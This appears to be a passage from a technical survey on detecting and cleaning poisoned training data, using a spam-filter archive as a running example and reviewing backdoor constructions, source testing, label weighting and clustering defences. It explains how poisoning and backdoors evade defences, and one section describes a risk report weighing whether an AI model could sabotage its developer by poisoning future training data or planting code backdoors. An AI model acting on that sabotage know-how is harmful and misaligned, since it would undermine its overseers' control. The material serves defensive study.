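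The method needs on the order of *nʳ* people for *n* items. For 50,000 messages and two labels each, that is about 2.5 billion people. The result still gives the company a reason to look for records of who supplied each label, because a learner cannot link one person's answers without them.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor more securely than anyone has proved a data poisoner can. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires an outside provider to train a classifier for loan applications. The provider returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets the provider reverse the decision on any application by changing a few insignificant digits.

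Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works for any classifier. The provider adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the answer if it does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. They call this black-box undetectability.

Their second construction is undetectable even in the white-box setting, where the inspector has the model's full description and the training data. It applies to certain algorithms that pass the data through randomly chosen functions before training a simple classifier on the outputs. The provider runs the prescribed algorithm on the unaltered data but uses the key to generate numbers that only look random. Telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers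 believe is intractable.

An inspector with unlimited computing power could still succeed against that construction. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) rules this out for a large class of deep networks. Its honest and backdoored models have nearly the same probability distribution, so extra computing power hardly helps an inspector tell them apart. However, this is a different kind of backdoor, which lets the trainer find very different inputs to which the network gives unusually similar outputs.

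Neither result shows that poison in an archive is undetectable. The dishonest provider doesn't need to touch the data, so cleaning the data would not help. But a spammer who poisons the company's archive does not control the random numbers the company uses to train its own filter. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making the provider prove that it ran the training correctly with honest randomness. Training on a poisoned archive would pass that check, because the attacker wants the company to train correctly on the poisoned data.

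Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably fail their test of undetectability, because existing defences can find statistical traces of them in a network's internal features. But Khaddaj and colleagues report that attackers who know about such defences can avoid leaving these traces. The company does face the kind of backdoor a trainer can plant if it builds its filter on a model that someone else trained.

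### Assumptions that can take the place of trusted data

A defender without trusted data can still choose among several assumptions. The choice matters because each fails differently, and the failure can be hard to notice.

Counting labels can't confirm that poison is rare, even though that seems the safest assumption. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) reports that some labels in its clean training data were already far more common than others, so extra samples in the attacker's target class may not stand out. Some defences guarantee their predictions by ignoring rare features and relying only on those that occur in more samples than the attacker could have poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues object that many features important for accuracy are also rare, so these defences lose useful information.

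One detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data: adding a sample that contains the trigger changes the model's output more than adding a sample with any other equally common feature. The argument for this assumption is that, if it were false, some other feature would have made a better trigger. The assumption can still fail when there is so much poison that further poisoned samples make no difference.

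| Assumption | How a defender can use it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Poison is rare | Rely on what most samples agree on | An attacker who floods one class; honest samples that are rare but important |
| Poison is atypical for its label | Remove samples that seem to belong to another class | Clean-label attacks; adaptive attacks that make poisoned and clean samples look alike inside the network |
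| The trigger is the strongest feature | Find the samples that share the most influential feature | An equally strong natural feature, such as the tennis ball; so much poison that adding more has no effect |
| The model learns poison faster than clean data | Flag the samples that the model fits first | A faint or varied trigger that takes longer to learn; easy clean samples, such as form letters |
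| Poison comes only from some sources | Compare sources, or limit the influence of each | An attacker with many accounts; a trusted source that the attacker has taken over; false records of origin |
| Poison entered only during some period | Use data from before that period as a reference | An attack that began earlier than the defender thinks; false dates; later edits that leave the original date in place |

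## Using records of origin and time, and dealing with insiders

Two of these assumptions, about sources and about dates, depend on records, so the company's first step is to find out what records it has. Every email lists a sender and a date, but the sender can forge both. The company's mail server may have kept a more reliable log of which machine delivered each message and when. A filing log might also show whether an employee or the blacklist put a message in the spam folder. If the company introduced the blacklist in 2018, nobody could have used it to poison the folder before then, but older messages could still contain poison that arrived by another route.

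The company may have good reason to trust the source of some messages, such as its own staff's outgoing mail. Those messages would give it a base set, so it would no longer face the embedded scenario. But a base set of outgoing mail would be all ham, so it could reveal poison that makes the filter block honest mail but not poison that makes it let spam through. If the company trusts none of its sources, it can still use the records to sort the archive into groups and test each group.

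### Testing one source at a time

In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed a defence of this kind and tested it on simulated networks of sensors. They assume that an attacker can take over some of the sources but not all, and that nobody can forge the record of which source supplied which sample. In the easier version, the defender also has a trusted test set and works through the sources as follows:

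1. Sort the untrusted samples into groups by source.
2. Train one model on all the groups and another on all but one.
3. Compare the accuracy of the two models on the trusted test set.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, remove that group permanently. Then test the next one.

The defender has to choose what counts as a source, which could be a device, a location, a user account or a version of the devices' software. If attackers exploited a fault in one software version, grouping by version puts all the poisoned data in one group, while grouping by location spreads it across several.

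Testing whole groups makes the effect of poison much easier to see. In the SpamBayes example, removing one of a hundred attack messages hardly lowered a word's spam score. If one sender sent all hundred, removing that sender's messages brings the score back from 0.908 to 0.09. Grouping also saves work. With 1,000 samples from 20 sources, the defender needs 20 tests, whereas RONI would need 1,000. Even testing every combination of sources would take only about a million tests (2²⁰), compared with about 10³⁰¹ for every combination of samples.

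Without a trusted test set, the company would need the second version of the defence, which randomly splits each source's samples into a training half and an evaluation half. To test a source, it trains one model with that source's training half and one without it, then compares them on the evaluation halves of all the other sources. If the model without the source does better, the company removes both halves of that source's data.

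The defender must leave the suspect source's samples out of the evaluation set, because a model trained on poisoned samples can score well on others from the same source. Baracaldo and colleagues show this with a simulation in which each sample is a number *x*, and the best rule is to label it 1 if *x* is above 0 and 0 if it is below. A compromised source adds ten samples at *x* = 10 and twenty at *x* = 1, all labelled 0. A model trained on everything puts the boundary at 2.84, and removing the source from the training data moves it to −0.20, close to the best value of 0. But if the source's samples stay in the evaluation set, those at *x* = 1 now count as errors, and measured accuracy falls from 82% to 78%, so the source appears helpful. Without those samples, accuracy rises from 82% to 93%, and the defender correctly removes the source. The defender needs a record of origin to know which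 evaluation samples to leave out.

### What the experiments found

The 2017 experiments tested only the version with a trusted test set. One used data with two features and two classes. The attacker took legitimate samples, flipped their labels and moved them closer to the other class. All the poison came from compromised devices, which supplied nothing else. The table gives the average accuracy when each device supplied 50 samples, with an improved version of RONI for comparison.

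| Share of devices compromised | No defence | Improved RONI | Testing by source | Training on clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

Testing by source did much better than RONI when there was a lot of poison, but with 10% of devices compromised it did worse than no defence, probably because it removed honest devices. Leaving out an honest device hardly changes accuracy, so the model trained without it can score slightly higher by chance, and the 2017 method removes a source however small the difference. The results also varied with group size. When each device supplied 100 samples, the method stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

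In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues added a threshold to protect honest sources. The defender takes a batch of trusted samples as large as one group, trains models with and without it, and records the change in accuracy. After twenty such trials, the defender removes a source only if leaving it out improves accuracy by more than the average change plus one standard deviation. With this threshold, the method improved accuracy even when 70% of the devices were compromised. But if the changes follow a normal distribution, about 16% of honest sources, or three out of 19, will still exceed the threshold and be removed. The company can't set the threshold this way because the trials need trusted samples.

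In the two papers, doing better than no defence in the easier version took 100 to 120 trusted samples, and coming close to a model trained only on clean data took 280 to 380. Those figures are for a problem with two features, and a spam filter that looks at thousands of words may well need more.

Only one experiment tests the version that the company would need. In the follow-up, Baracaldo and colleagues trained a classifier on a small set of handwritten 4s and 0s, and poisoned the set with an attack designed to do as much damage as possible to that type of classifier. Testing by source improved the classifier when 8% or 17% of the devices were compromised. At 25% it was no better than having no defence, although the paper says in its discussion of related work that the method still helps at that level. Each result is an average of five trials. This is thin evidence for relying on the method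 to clean a ten-year mail archive.

### When testing by source fails

Two compromised sources can hide each other from the test. In another simulation by Baracaldo and colleagues, source A adds 40 samples at *x* = 5 and source B adds 40 at *x* = 2.5, all falsely labelled 0, which moves the boundary from 0 to 4.54. Removing A moves the boundary back towards 0, but the model then misclassifies B's evaluation samples, so accuracy falls from 89% to 78% and A passes the test. B can also place its samples so that an honest source seems harmful. Testing B still exposes it in these examples, so Baracaldo and colleagues suggest retesting the other sources whenever one turns out to be poisonous. The number of tests then grows with the square of the number of sources, so 20 sources could need up to about 400 tests.

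An attacker can also put a few poisoned samples in each source. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 samples are poisoned, two from each of the 20 sources. Removing any one source leaves 38 poisoned samples out of 950, so the poisoning rate is still 4%, and the defender has thrown away 48 clean samples to get rid of two poisoned ones. The same problem arises when the attacker gets a few samples into a mostly honest source's data. Baracaldo and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could control more than a small portion of Twitter or credit card accounts. The assumption is weaker for email, where a spammer can open new accounts at almost no cost.

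Like RONI, testing by source would probably miss a backdoor, but records of origin and time can still help detect one. If the server log shows that one unknown machine delivered all 500 letters ending with the Pascal quotation in a week, the company has good reason to be suspicious. If a known supplier sent them over ten years, the company can ask the supplier about them.

Messages without any record would have to form their own group, and if they make up half the archive, removing them discards half the data. Even a perfect record may describe a manipulated source. The follow-up paper gives the example of a regulator that measures factory emissions with sensors, each of which signs its readings using tiny manufacturing differences in its chip. A factory manager can't forge the signature but can release a harmful chemical next to the sensor on days when the air is expected to be good. Although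 every record of origin is correct, a model trained on the readings may then fail to learn that the chemical pollutes the air.

### Insiders who supply labels

Insiders have legitimate access to the data or the systems around it, so the danger they pose depends on what they can change. The least access that allows poisoning is the ability to label samples. If the company pays people to sort its mail, it can assign each message to several of them, record who gave which label, and then estimate how far to trust each person.

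Suppose that five workers label every message as spam or ham. Three are honest and independently give the right answer 80% of the time, while the other two always lie. A majority vote is right only when all three honest workers are right, which happens 51% of the time. The company can do better by giving each worker *j* a weight of

$$w_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j},$$

where *p* is the probability that the worker's answer is right, and adding up the weighted votes for each label. A worker who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and one who guesses gets 0. One who is right only 20% of the time gets −1.39, which means that the company counts that worker's vote for the opposite label. The size of the weight therefore reflects how much the worker knows, and a clearly negative weight suggests an intention to mislead.

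The simplest way to estimate *p* is to mix in test questions, which are messages whose correct label the company already knows. In this example, an honest worker would get about 16 of 20 test questions right, and a liar would get none. But somebody has to verify those 20 labels first, and a worker who can recognise the test questions can answer them honestly and lie about everything else.

Without test questions, the company can start from the majority vote and improve it step by step. In the example, honest workers agree with the majority 71% of the time and liars 49% of the time. If the company uses these figures as estimates of *p*, the liars get a weight close to zero, and the new weighted vote is right 90% of the time. Honest workers agree with the new labels 84% of the time and liars 10%, so the liars' weights become strongly negative and the next vote is right 99% of the time.

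If three of the five workers lie, the same procedure ends with every label reversed, because it starts from a majority that is always wrong. Nobody can tell from the answers alone which group is honest, for the same reason that one half was the limit when estimating an average, but a few test questions would make it possible to tell.

A careful insider would lie only some of the time. Someone who labels everything correctly except spam with the Pascal quotation, which might be one message in a hundred, loses at most one percentage point of accuracy and so keeps almost full weight when workers are weighted by accuracy. Only other workers' answers on those messages can then correct the labels, so having several people label each message matters more than weighting them well. Baracaldo and colleagues mention two earlier defences against malicious labelling, one of which needs clean data, and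 note that neither uses records of where the labels came from.

Developers of large AI models also depend on outside labellers. NIST points out that attackers may target the later stages of training, for which developers often collect examples and judgements from many people. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic confirmed in 2026 that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. They used models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable, and the route stayed open for several weeks. The contractors misused models rather than poisoning data, but Anthropic acknowledged that it had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report.

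### Insiders who can change samples or records

An employee with access to the archive could edit the stored messages. The company can detect such edits if it has kept a cryptographic hash of each message, a short code that changes if anything in the message changes. If the archive was clean in 2020 and an insider edited it later, the company could use hashes from that year, which the insider must not have been able to alter, to find and remove every edited message even without a backup. It would then know that the remaining messages from 2020 were clean.

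The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends hashes as part of a larger system in which organisations cryptographically sign the original data, and anyone who later changes the data signs the new version. A database should record these changes in a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, so that no one person can secretly alter the data. Before each training run, the developer should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database. The guidance also recommends protecting data against insiders from the moment it arrives.

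An insider who can rewrite the records could make a poisoned message appear to come from a trusted supplier, or to predate the attack. The ledger is meant to prevent this. In a common design, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. An insider can still add a false entry, but the signature shows whose key they used. The NSA warns that credentials recording a piece of content's origin and edits don't establish whether the content is true.

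The guidance reports no experiments on how much poisoning this advice prevents. Baracaldo and colleagues did run experiments, but they assumed the records were tamper-proof and assigned the simulated samples to devices themselves. They therefore tested what a defender can do with reliable records, but not whether records stay reliable when an insider attacks them.

NIST also recommends access controls and proof of provenance and integrity against targeted poisoning, which it describes as notoriously hard to defend against. For availability attacks, it suggests that developers add these protections to a data set after sanitizing it. If the company signed its archive before cleaning it, poisoned messages would carry the same signature as clean ones. NIST also describes "poison forensics", which traces an attack noticed in a working model back to the training samples responsible. If the company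 had records of who supplied those samples, it could then examine everything else from the same person.

### Insiders with access to tests or code

Source B's evaluation samples in the simulation above show that an insider with access to the validation set could make poison look useful and honest sources look harmful. The insider would not need to add training data if an accomplice had supplied some. It therefore makes sense for the company to put different people in charge of the training and validation data, and to keep hashes of both.

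If an insider can change the training code, cleaning and signing the data offer no protection. NIST describes an attack on dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a neural network during training. By manipulating which parts are switched off, an attacker can make the finished model less accurate on chosen classes without changing any samples. NIST calls protection against this kind of attack a critical open problem. Methods for verifying other kinds of software might help, but the randomness in machine learning makes training code harder to verify. Verification is easier if the company uses a naive Bayes filter, because training one involves only counting words. A colleague with an independent copy of the program could repeat the training on the same data and should get the same filter. With a large neural network, a malicious trainer could hide a backdoor in the random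 numbers used for training.

The insider may also be an AI system. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers whether its model Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic uses heavily for coding and generating data, could sabotage the company's work. It examines eight routes, including poisoning the training data of future models and planting backdoors in code. The report rates the overall risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible", citing internal monitoring, security controls and tests for dangerous goals. That rating is Anthropic's judgement of its own model across all eight routes, so it doesn't measure how well the company would detect poisoned data. NDTV quotes Anthropic as expecting backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch".

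## Cleaning a data set by modelling how its classes are distributed

If records are missing, or an insider may have changed them, the company must rely on the messages themselves. Much poison is atypical for its label. For example, a business letter in the spam folder resembles the letters in the ham folder more than it resembles other spam. Li and colleagues (2024) use this difference to clean a data set in the embedded scenario. They designed their method to defend classifiers against availability attacks, and it needs neither clean samples nor an estimate of the poisoning rate.

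### Describing each class as a mixture

Ham is not all one kind of text. The ham folder might contain invoices, newsletters and notes between colleagues, each with its own vocabulary. A mixture model therefore describes a class as several groups, called components. For text, a component is essentially a list of word frequencies. The probability of a message *x* in class *c* is

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j \, P(x \mid \Lambda_j),$$

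where α is the share of the class that belongs to component *j*, and Λ stands for that component's parameters. An algorithm called expectation-maximization fits the mixture by repeating two steps. It estimates which components best explain each message, then recalculates each component from the messages it explains.

More components always allow a closer fit, and in the extreme case every message could have its own. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) counters this by charging for each parameter:

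$$\text{BIC} = \frac{|\theta|}{2}\ln T - \ln P(D \mid \theta).$$

Here |θ| is the number of parameters, T is the number of training samples, and the last term is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model makes the data D more probable. For each class, Li and colleagues try mixtures of up to 25 components and keep the one with the lowest BIC, raising the limit if 25 is best. On an unpoisoned collection of emails, this gave 21 components for ham and 18 for spam.

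Those emails contained about 30,000 different words. If every component had its own frequency for each word, a single component would add about 147,000 to the BIC, and minimizing the BIC would give far too few components. Li and colleagues avoid this by letting components share parameters. For photographs, they fit bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the internal features of a neural network trained on the poisoned data.

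### Moving samples to the class that fits them

Once every class has a mixture, the method looks for changes that lower the total BIC:

1. For each component in each class, calculate the effect of removing it. Its samples go to whichever remaining components fit them best, in any class.
2. Also calculate the effect of revising it. Only the samples that fit another class better leave, and the component is re-estimated from the rest.
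3. Make the one change that lowers the total BIC most, and update the components that received samples.
4. Repeat until no change lowers the BIC.
5. Discard every sample that has ended up in a different class from its label, and train the classifier on the rest.

Suppose the archive has 10,000 messages, and one component of the spam class has four parameters and contains 50 messages that read like business letters. Each parameter adds half the natural logarithm of 10,000, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the BIC, so removing the component cuts this penalty by 18.4 nats. If the 50 messages fit the ham components slightly less well, and the total log-likelihood falls by 10 nats, the BIC still drops by 8.4 and the component is removed. If the log-likelihood falls by 30 nats, the BIC rises by 11.6 and the component stays. Revising a component doesn't change the number of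 parameters, so it lowers the BIC only if the log-likelihood rises.

The method makes the best single change at each step, which doesn't guarantee the best overall result. It cannot restore a component it has removed, although individual samples can move back to their original class. Li and colleagues suggest that reducing the weight of a suspect component might be safer than removing it, because it may also contain many honest samples.

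The BIC also can't be used to tell an original group of messages from a copy. If an attacker copies a whole group of ham messages into the spam folder, the two components are identical and removing either one changes the BIC by the same amount, so the method could discard the original. The limit of one half therefore also applies to each component, and an attacker needs far fewer messages to match one component than to match the whole class.

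Earlier versions avoided some of this difficulty by assuming more. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2018), which dealt with spam filters, used the BIC to decide whether the data needed a second component. The BIC selected two components even when the attack was weak, which activated the defence. *A Scalable Mixture Model Based Defense Against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2020) assumed that the attacker poisons only one of two classes and that the defender knows which, so the defender can use the other class as a clean reference.

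### Results on email

Li and colleagues tested the 2024 method on the TREC 2005 email corpus (TREC05). Their training set had 8,651 ham and 8,835 spam messages, and they added up to 6,000 real emails with the wrong label. The table gives the accuracy of a linear support vector machine on 6,000 test emails. The nearest-neighbour defence is the relabelling method with K = 10.

| Mislabelled emails added | No defence | 2024 mixture method | 2020 predecessor | Nearest neighbours |
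|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 96.8% | 95.8% | 90.0% |
| 2,000 ham labelled spam | 84.6% | 95.3% | 91.2% | 88.3% |
| 4,000 ham labelled spam | 79.3% | 94.1% | 68.8% | 83.6% |
| 6,000 ham labelled spam | 75.0% | 93.3% | 57.0% | 77.5% |
| 4,000 spam labelled ham and 2,000 ham labelled spam | 71.1% | 87.3% | 71.5% | 83.7% |

With 6,000 ham messages in the spam class, the 2024 method caught 89% of the poison and discarded 6.5% of the clean emails. About 680 poisoned messages remained, or 4% of the cleaned set. Two other classifiers, logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, reached 93.7% and 94.2% after the same cleaning.

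The 2020 predecessor did worse than no defence in that test because the clean class was no longer specified. Li and colleagues applied it to ham and then to spam. It caught only 11% of the poison and discarded 39% of the clean emails, or about 6,800. It had probably used the poisoned spam as its reference and removed clean ham that resembled it.

The 2024 method also discards some clean emails when there is no attack, but the article gives two conflicting figures for how many. The figure in the text is 789 emails, which would be 4.5% of the training set, while the false positive rate in the table is 1.77%, or about 310 emails. Li and colleagues say these emails fit both classes about equally well. A classifier trained without them classified only 59% of them correctly, and overall accuracy rose slightly after their removal.

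The company couldn't use the method to tell whether an attack had happened. Li and colleagues treat a data set as poisoned if any sample ends up in another class. By that rule, four of the five unpoisoned data sets with reported false positive rates would count as poisoned.

### Results with more classes

On photographs, the method removed many more clean samples. Li and colleagues took five classes of CIFAR-10, with 20,000 training images, and added 4,000 mislabelled ones. The method caught 93% of the poison but also discarded 16% of the clean images, about 3,250. They write that almost no clean samples were falsely reported, which is true of some of their data sets but not of this one. Accuracy still rose from 74.3% to 84.2%, compared with 86.3% for a network trained on the unpoisoned images. In these tests, the method also did better than either training with noisy gradients or using ensembles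 trained on separate parts of the data.

The features caused some of the false positives. When Li and colleagues used features from a separately trained encoder, the method discarded 8% of the clean images and accuracy reached 85.9%, slightly below that of nearest neighbours with the same features.

The most heavily poisoned test used five topics from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from online discussion groups. At a poisoning ratio of 50%, cleaning raised accuracy from 42% to 81%. It isn't clear whether this ratio means that half the data were poisoned. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, Li and colleagues describe 800 mislabelled images added to 4,000 clean ones as a ratio of 20%. If they calculated the ratio the same way here, 50% would mean one poisoned message for every two clean ones, or a third of the set.

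In either case, the attack was easier to clean up than its size suggests. Each mislabelled message went to one of the other four topics at random, so no single wrong topic would make up more than about an eighth of a class, and the true topic was still by far the largest group. In a mail archive with only two classes, all the poison in the spam folder would be ham, and the attacker could concentrate on imitating one kind of ham.

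Cleaning helped less as the number of classes grew. With all 20 newsgroups poisoned, it raised accuracy from 38.7% to 63.2%, compared with 76.0% without an attack. With all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 poisoned, it raised accuracy only from 46.9% to 48.6%, recovering less than a fifth of the accuracy lost to the attack.

### Poison that fits its label

An attacker who knows about the method can choose samples that fit more than one class. Li and colleagues tested this on 20 Newsgroups by mislabelling the 100 messages in each class that were closest to a classifier's decision boundary. The method caught 68% of this poison, compared with 87% when they chose the messages at random. Without a defence, though, this attack lowered accuracy only to 79%, while the random one lowered it to 73%. Cleaning restored accuracy to about 90% in both cases.

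This adaptive attack is fairly mild, because the attacker only chooses which existing messages to mislabel. An attacker who could write new messages might place them more precisely. In the same experiment, the attack did the most damage to the 20% of test messages closest to the boundary, where accuracy was 62% before cleaning and 82% afterwards.

Clean-label poison is even harder to remove. Li and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with slightly altered images that made a network misclassify 93% of the attacker's chosen test images. Cleaning reduced this to 46%, compared with 61% for nearest neighbours. The method can find some of this poison because an image that looks like a dog to a person may have internal features closer to those of another class.

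The method might remove a backdoor from the mail archive, depending on which messages carry it. Spam with the Pascal quotation and a ham label should fit the spam class better than the ham class, so the method has a good chance of removing it. The 500 harmless letters with the same quotation are typical ham in every other respect, so the method would probably leave them in place.

### Trimming and SEVER in regression

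Regression models predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, rather than a class. A poisoned sample therefore has a value that is too high or too low, rather than a wrong class. A common defence is trimming, in which the defender fits the model to all the data, keeps a fixed number of samples with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats until the selection stops changing. TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues published in 2018, works this way.

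Trimming works when the false readings are the ones furthest from the average. In an invented example, seven uncompromised sensors report 6, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 14, which average 10, and an attacker adds three readings of 30. The average of all ten is 16, and the three false readings are furthest from it, so a defender who removes the three furthest readings recovers the true average exactly.

Suppose the attacker instead adds three readings of 13. The overall average is 10.9, and the three readings furthest from it are 6, 14 and 8, all honest. After refitting, trimming settles on removing 6, 8 and 9, which gives an average of 12.3. This is further from the truth than the untrimmed average of 10.9, even though the defender knew exactly how many readings were false.

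SEVER, which Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019, filters samples by their gradients. A sample's gradient is the direction and size of its push on the model's parameters during training. Poisoned samples tend to push hard in a shared direction, so after training, the defender finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, removes the samples whose gradients extend furthest along it, and retrains. For linear regression with squared errors, a sample's gradient is its error multiplied by its input, so poison with small errors tends to have small gradients.

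SEVER also works for classification, and Li and colleagues included it in their comparison. At the highest poisoning ratio on 20 Newsgroups, it reached 40% accuracy, slightly below the 42% reached without a defence, even though it was given the true poisoning ratio. They couldn't run it on the email corpus because analysing the table of gradients, with about 20,000 rows and 60,000 columns, would have taken too much computation.

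### An attack that stays within the noise

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack around this weakness. The attacker chooses poisoned samples that maximize

$$\alpha\, L(D_{\text{val}}, w^*) - (1-\alpha)\, L(D_p, w_+)\, L(D_p, w_-),$$

after scaling the two terms to similar sizes. The first term is the poisoned model's error on validation data. The second is the risk of detection. It multiplies the errors of the poisoned samples, D_p, measured from two lines, one a standard deviation above the clean model's predictions and the other a standard deviation below. The risk is zero when all the poison lies on one of these lines, where it pulls the model in one direction but looks like ordinary noise. The weight α sets the balance between damage and stealth.

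The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on loan interest rates, heart disease data, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances, with up to 45% of the training data poisoned. At α = 0.1, where the attacker gives stealth the most weight, most of the defences they tested gave worse predictions than no defence. At α = 1, where the attacker ignores stealth, some defences helped only when less than about 15% of the data were poisoned.

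Part of this failure comes from the settings. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues made TRIM and SEVER reject 40% of the samples at every poisoning rate, so when only 10% of the data are poisoned, at least three-quarters of the rejected samples are honest. But even in a simpler synthetic test where TRIM knew the exact number of poisoned samples, it began to miss some when they made up about 24% of the data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think that this much poison moves the model so far that honest samples have errors as large as the poisoned ones.

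### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence, BayesClean, that doesn't need to know how many samples to reject. It uses Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean and a variance. For an input *x*, the variance is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} + x^{\mathsf T}\Sigma\, x.$$

BayesClean rejects samples that fall too far outside a range of acceptable values. The width of this range depends on the estimated noise in the data and on uncertainty about the model's parameters. Poison that disagrees with the honest data increases the noise estimate, so the range widens as the attack grows.

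In the experiments, the limit was half a standard deviation. If errors follow a normal distribution, only 38% of honest samples fall within that distance of the prediction, so the defender would discard most of an unpoisoned data set. The published algorithm compares absolute values in a way that isn't symmetric around the prediction, so it could reject a different share. On the ten sensor readings, the symmetric rule keeps only 10, 11 and 12. Their average of 11 is much better than the 12.3 from trimming, but no better than the 10.9 without a defence.

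On the four real data sets, BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than 20% to 30% of the samples were poisoned, including when the attack was stealthy. At lower rates, it was roughly as good as the others against aggressive attacks. It was less reliable for neural networks, where defences sometimes increased the error.

These results may overstate how well BayesClean works. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues scaled the data using the mean and standard deviation of the clean training set, which an embedded defender doesn't have. They also designed the attack without taking BayesClean into account. An attacker who knew BayesClean's limit could try to keep poisoned samples within it.

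### Clustering network traffic

The mixture method looks for samples that fit another class, so it is little help against a clean-label backdoor, which adds a trigger to genuine samples. In *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues instead look for unusual groups within a class. Their example is a classifier that distinguishes benign traffic from the traffic of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. An attacker adds a trigger to some benign training samples and later uses it to disguise malicious traffic as benign.

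The defence first trains a decision tree to find the features that matter most, because an effective trigger is likely to use them. In the experiments, this reduced about 1,100 features to four. It then sorts the samples labelled benign into clusters and proceeds as follows:

1. Treat the largest cluster as clean, and train a model on it together with all the samples labelled malicious.
2. Measure the model's average loss on each remaining cluster.
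3. Add the clusters with the lowest loss to the clean set, 5% of all clusters at a time, and retrain after each addition.
4. Stop when the clean set contains 80% of the clusters.
5. Discard the remaining clusters, or "patch" them by replacing their most important features with values from the clean set.

Severi and colleagues tested the defence on recorded traffic from the Neris botnet, poisoning 0.1% to 5% of the training data. The table gives the results for gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. The F1 score combines the share of malicious traffic that the model detects with the share of its alarms that are correct.

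| Treatment of suspect clusters | Attack success rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 51–88% | Not reported |
| Discard | 0–6.5% | 86–97% |
| Patch | 0–11% | 91–95% |

Patching preserves more of the rare but legitimate traffic than discarding, but lets slightly more attacks through. The results were much worse for a neural network, whose F1 score after discarding was 46% to 65%, too low for a useful detector. A stealthier trigger that imitated normal relationships between features also got past the filter more often, with 31% to 65% of its poisoned samples staying in the clean set, although Severi and colleagues note that this trigger was less effective to begin with.

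The defence needs no verified samples, but it assumes that the poison is only in the benign class and that the largest cluster is clean. The first assumption is reasonable in network security, where an attacker usually wants malicious traffic to pass as benign and can't change the labels. It would be riskier for the mail archive, where poison could be in either folder. Severi and colleagues chose the 80% threshold because it worked well in experiments where they knew which samples were poisoned, and the company couldn't check the threshold that way on its own archive.

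An attacker could exploit the threshold by adding noisy samples to many clusters. If those clusters had a higher loss than the poisoned ones, the defence would discard them and let the poison into the clean set. Severi and colleagues consider this attack relatively easy to carry out but hard to hide, since it requires changing much of the training data. They discuss it and other adaptive attacks but don't test them. The 500 letters with the Pascal quotation might get through without any added noise, because a model trained on other ham could have a low loss on them, and the defence would then accept them early.

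## Finding backdoor samples in a trained network's internal features

A filter trained on a poisoned archive can help to find the poison. When spam carrying the Pascal quotation has been labelled ham, the filter puts it in the same class as genuine ham, but it responds to the quotation rather than to ordinary business vocabulary. This difference may show up in the network's activations, the numbers its units compute from each input. Several defences therefore train a network on the whole suspect set, record every training sample's activations in one of the last layers, and look within each class for a group whose activations differ from the rest. These defences work without clean samples but require a rule for deciding which group is poison and how much of it to remove.

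### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed what they believed to be the first method for finding backdoor samples without any trusted data:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training sample.
2. Take one class at a time and compress each sample's activations to ten numbers, because distances between samples become less informative in very many dimensions.
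3. Split the class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means splits every class in two, including clean ones. Chen and colleagues tried three tests. One treats a cluster as poison if it is much smaller than the other. Another uses the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The third retrains the network without the suspect cluster and then uses the new network to classify that cluster's samples. If the network gives *l* of them their original label and *p* of them the most common other label, the cluster counts as poison when *l*/*p* is below 1.

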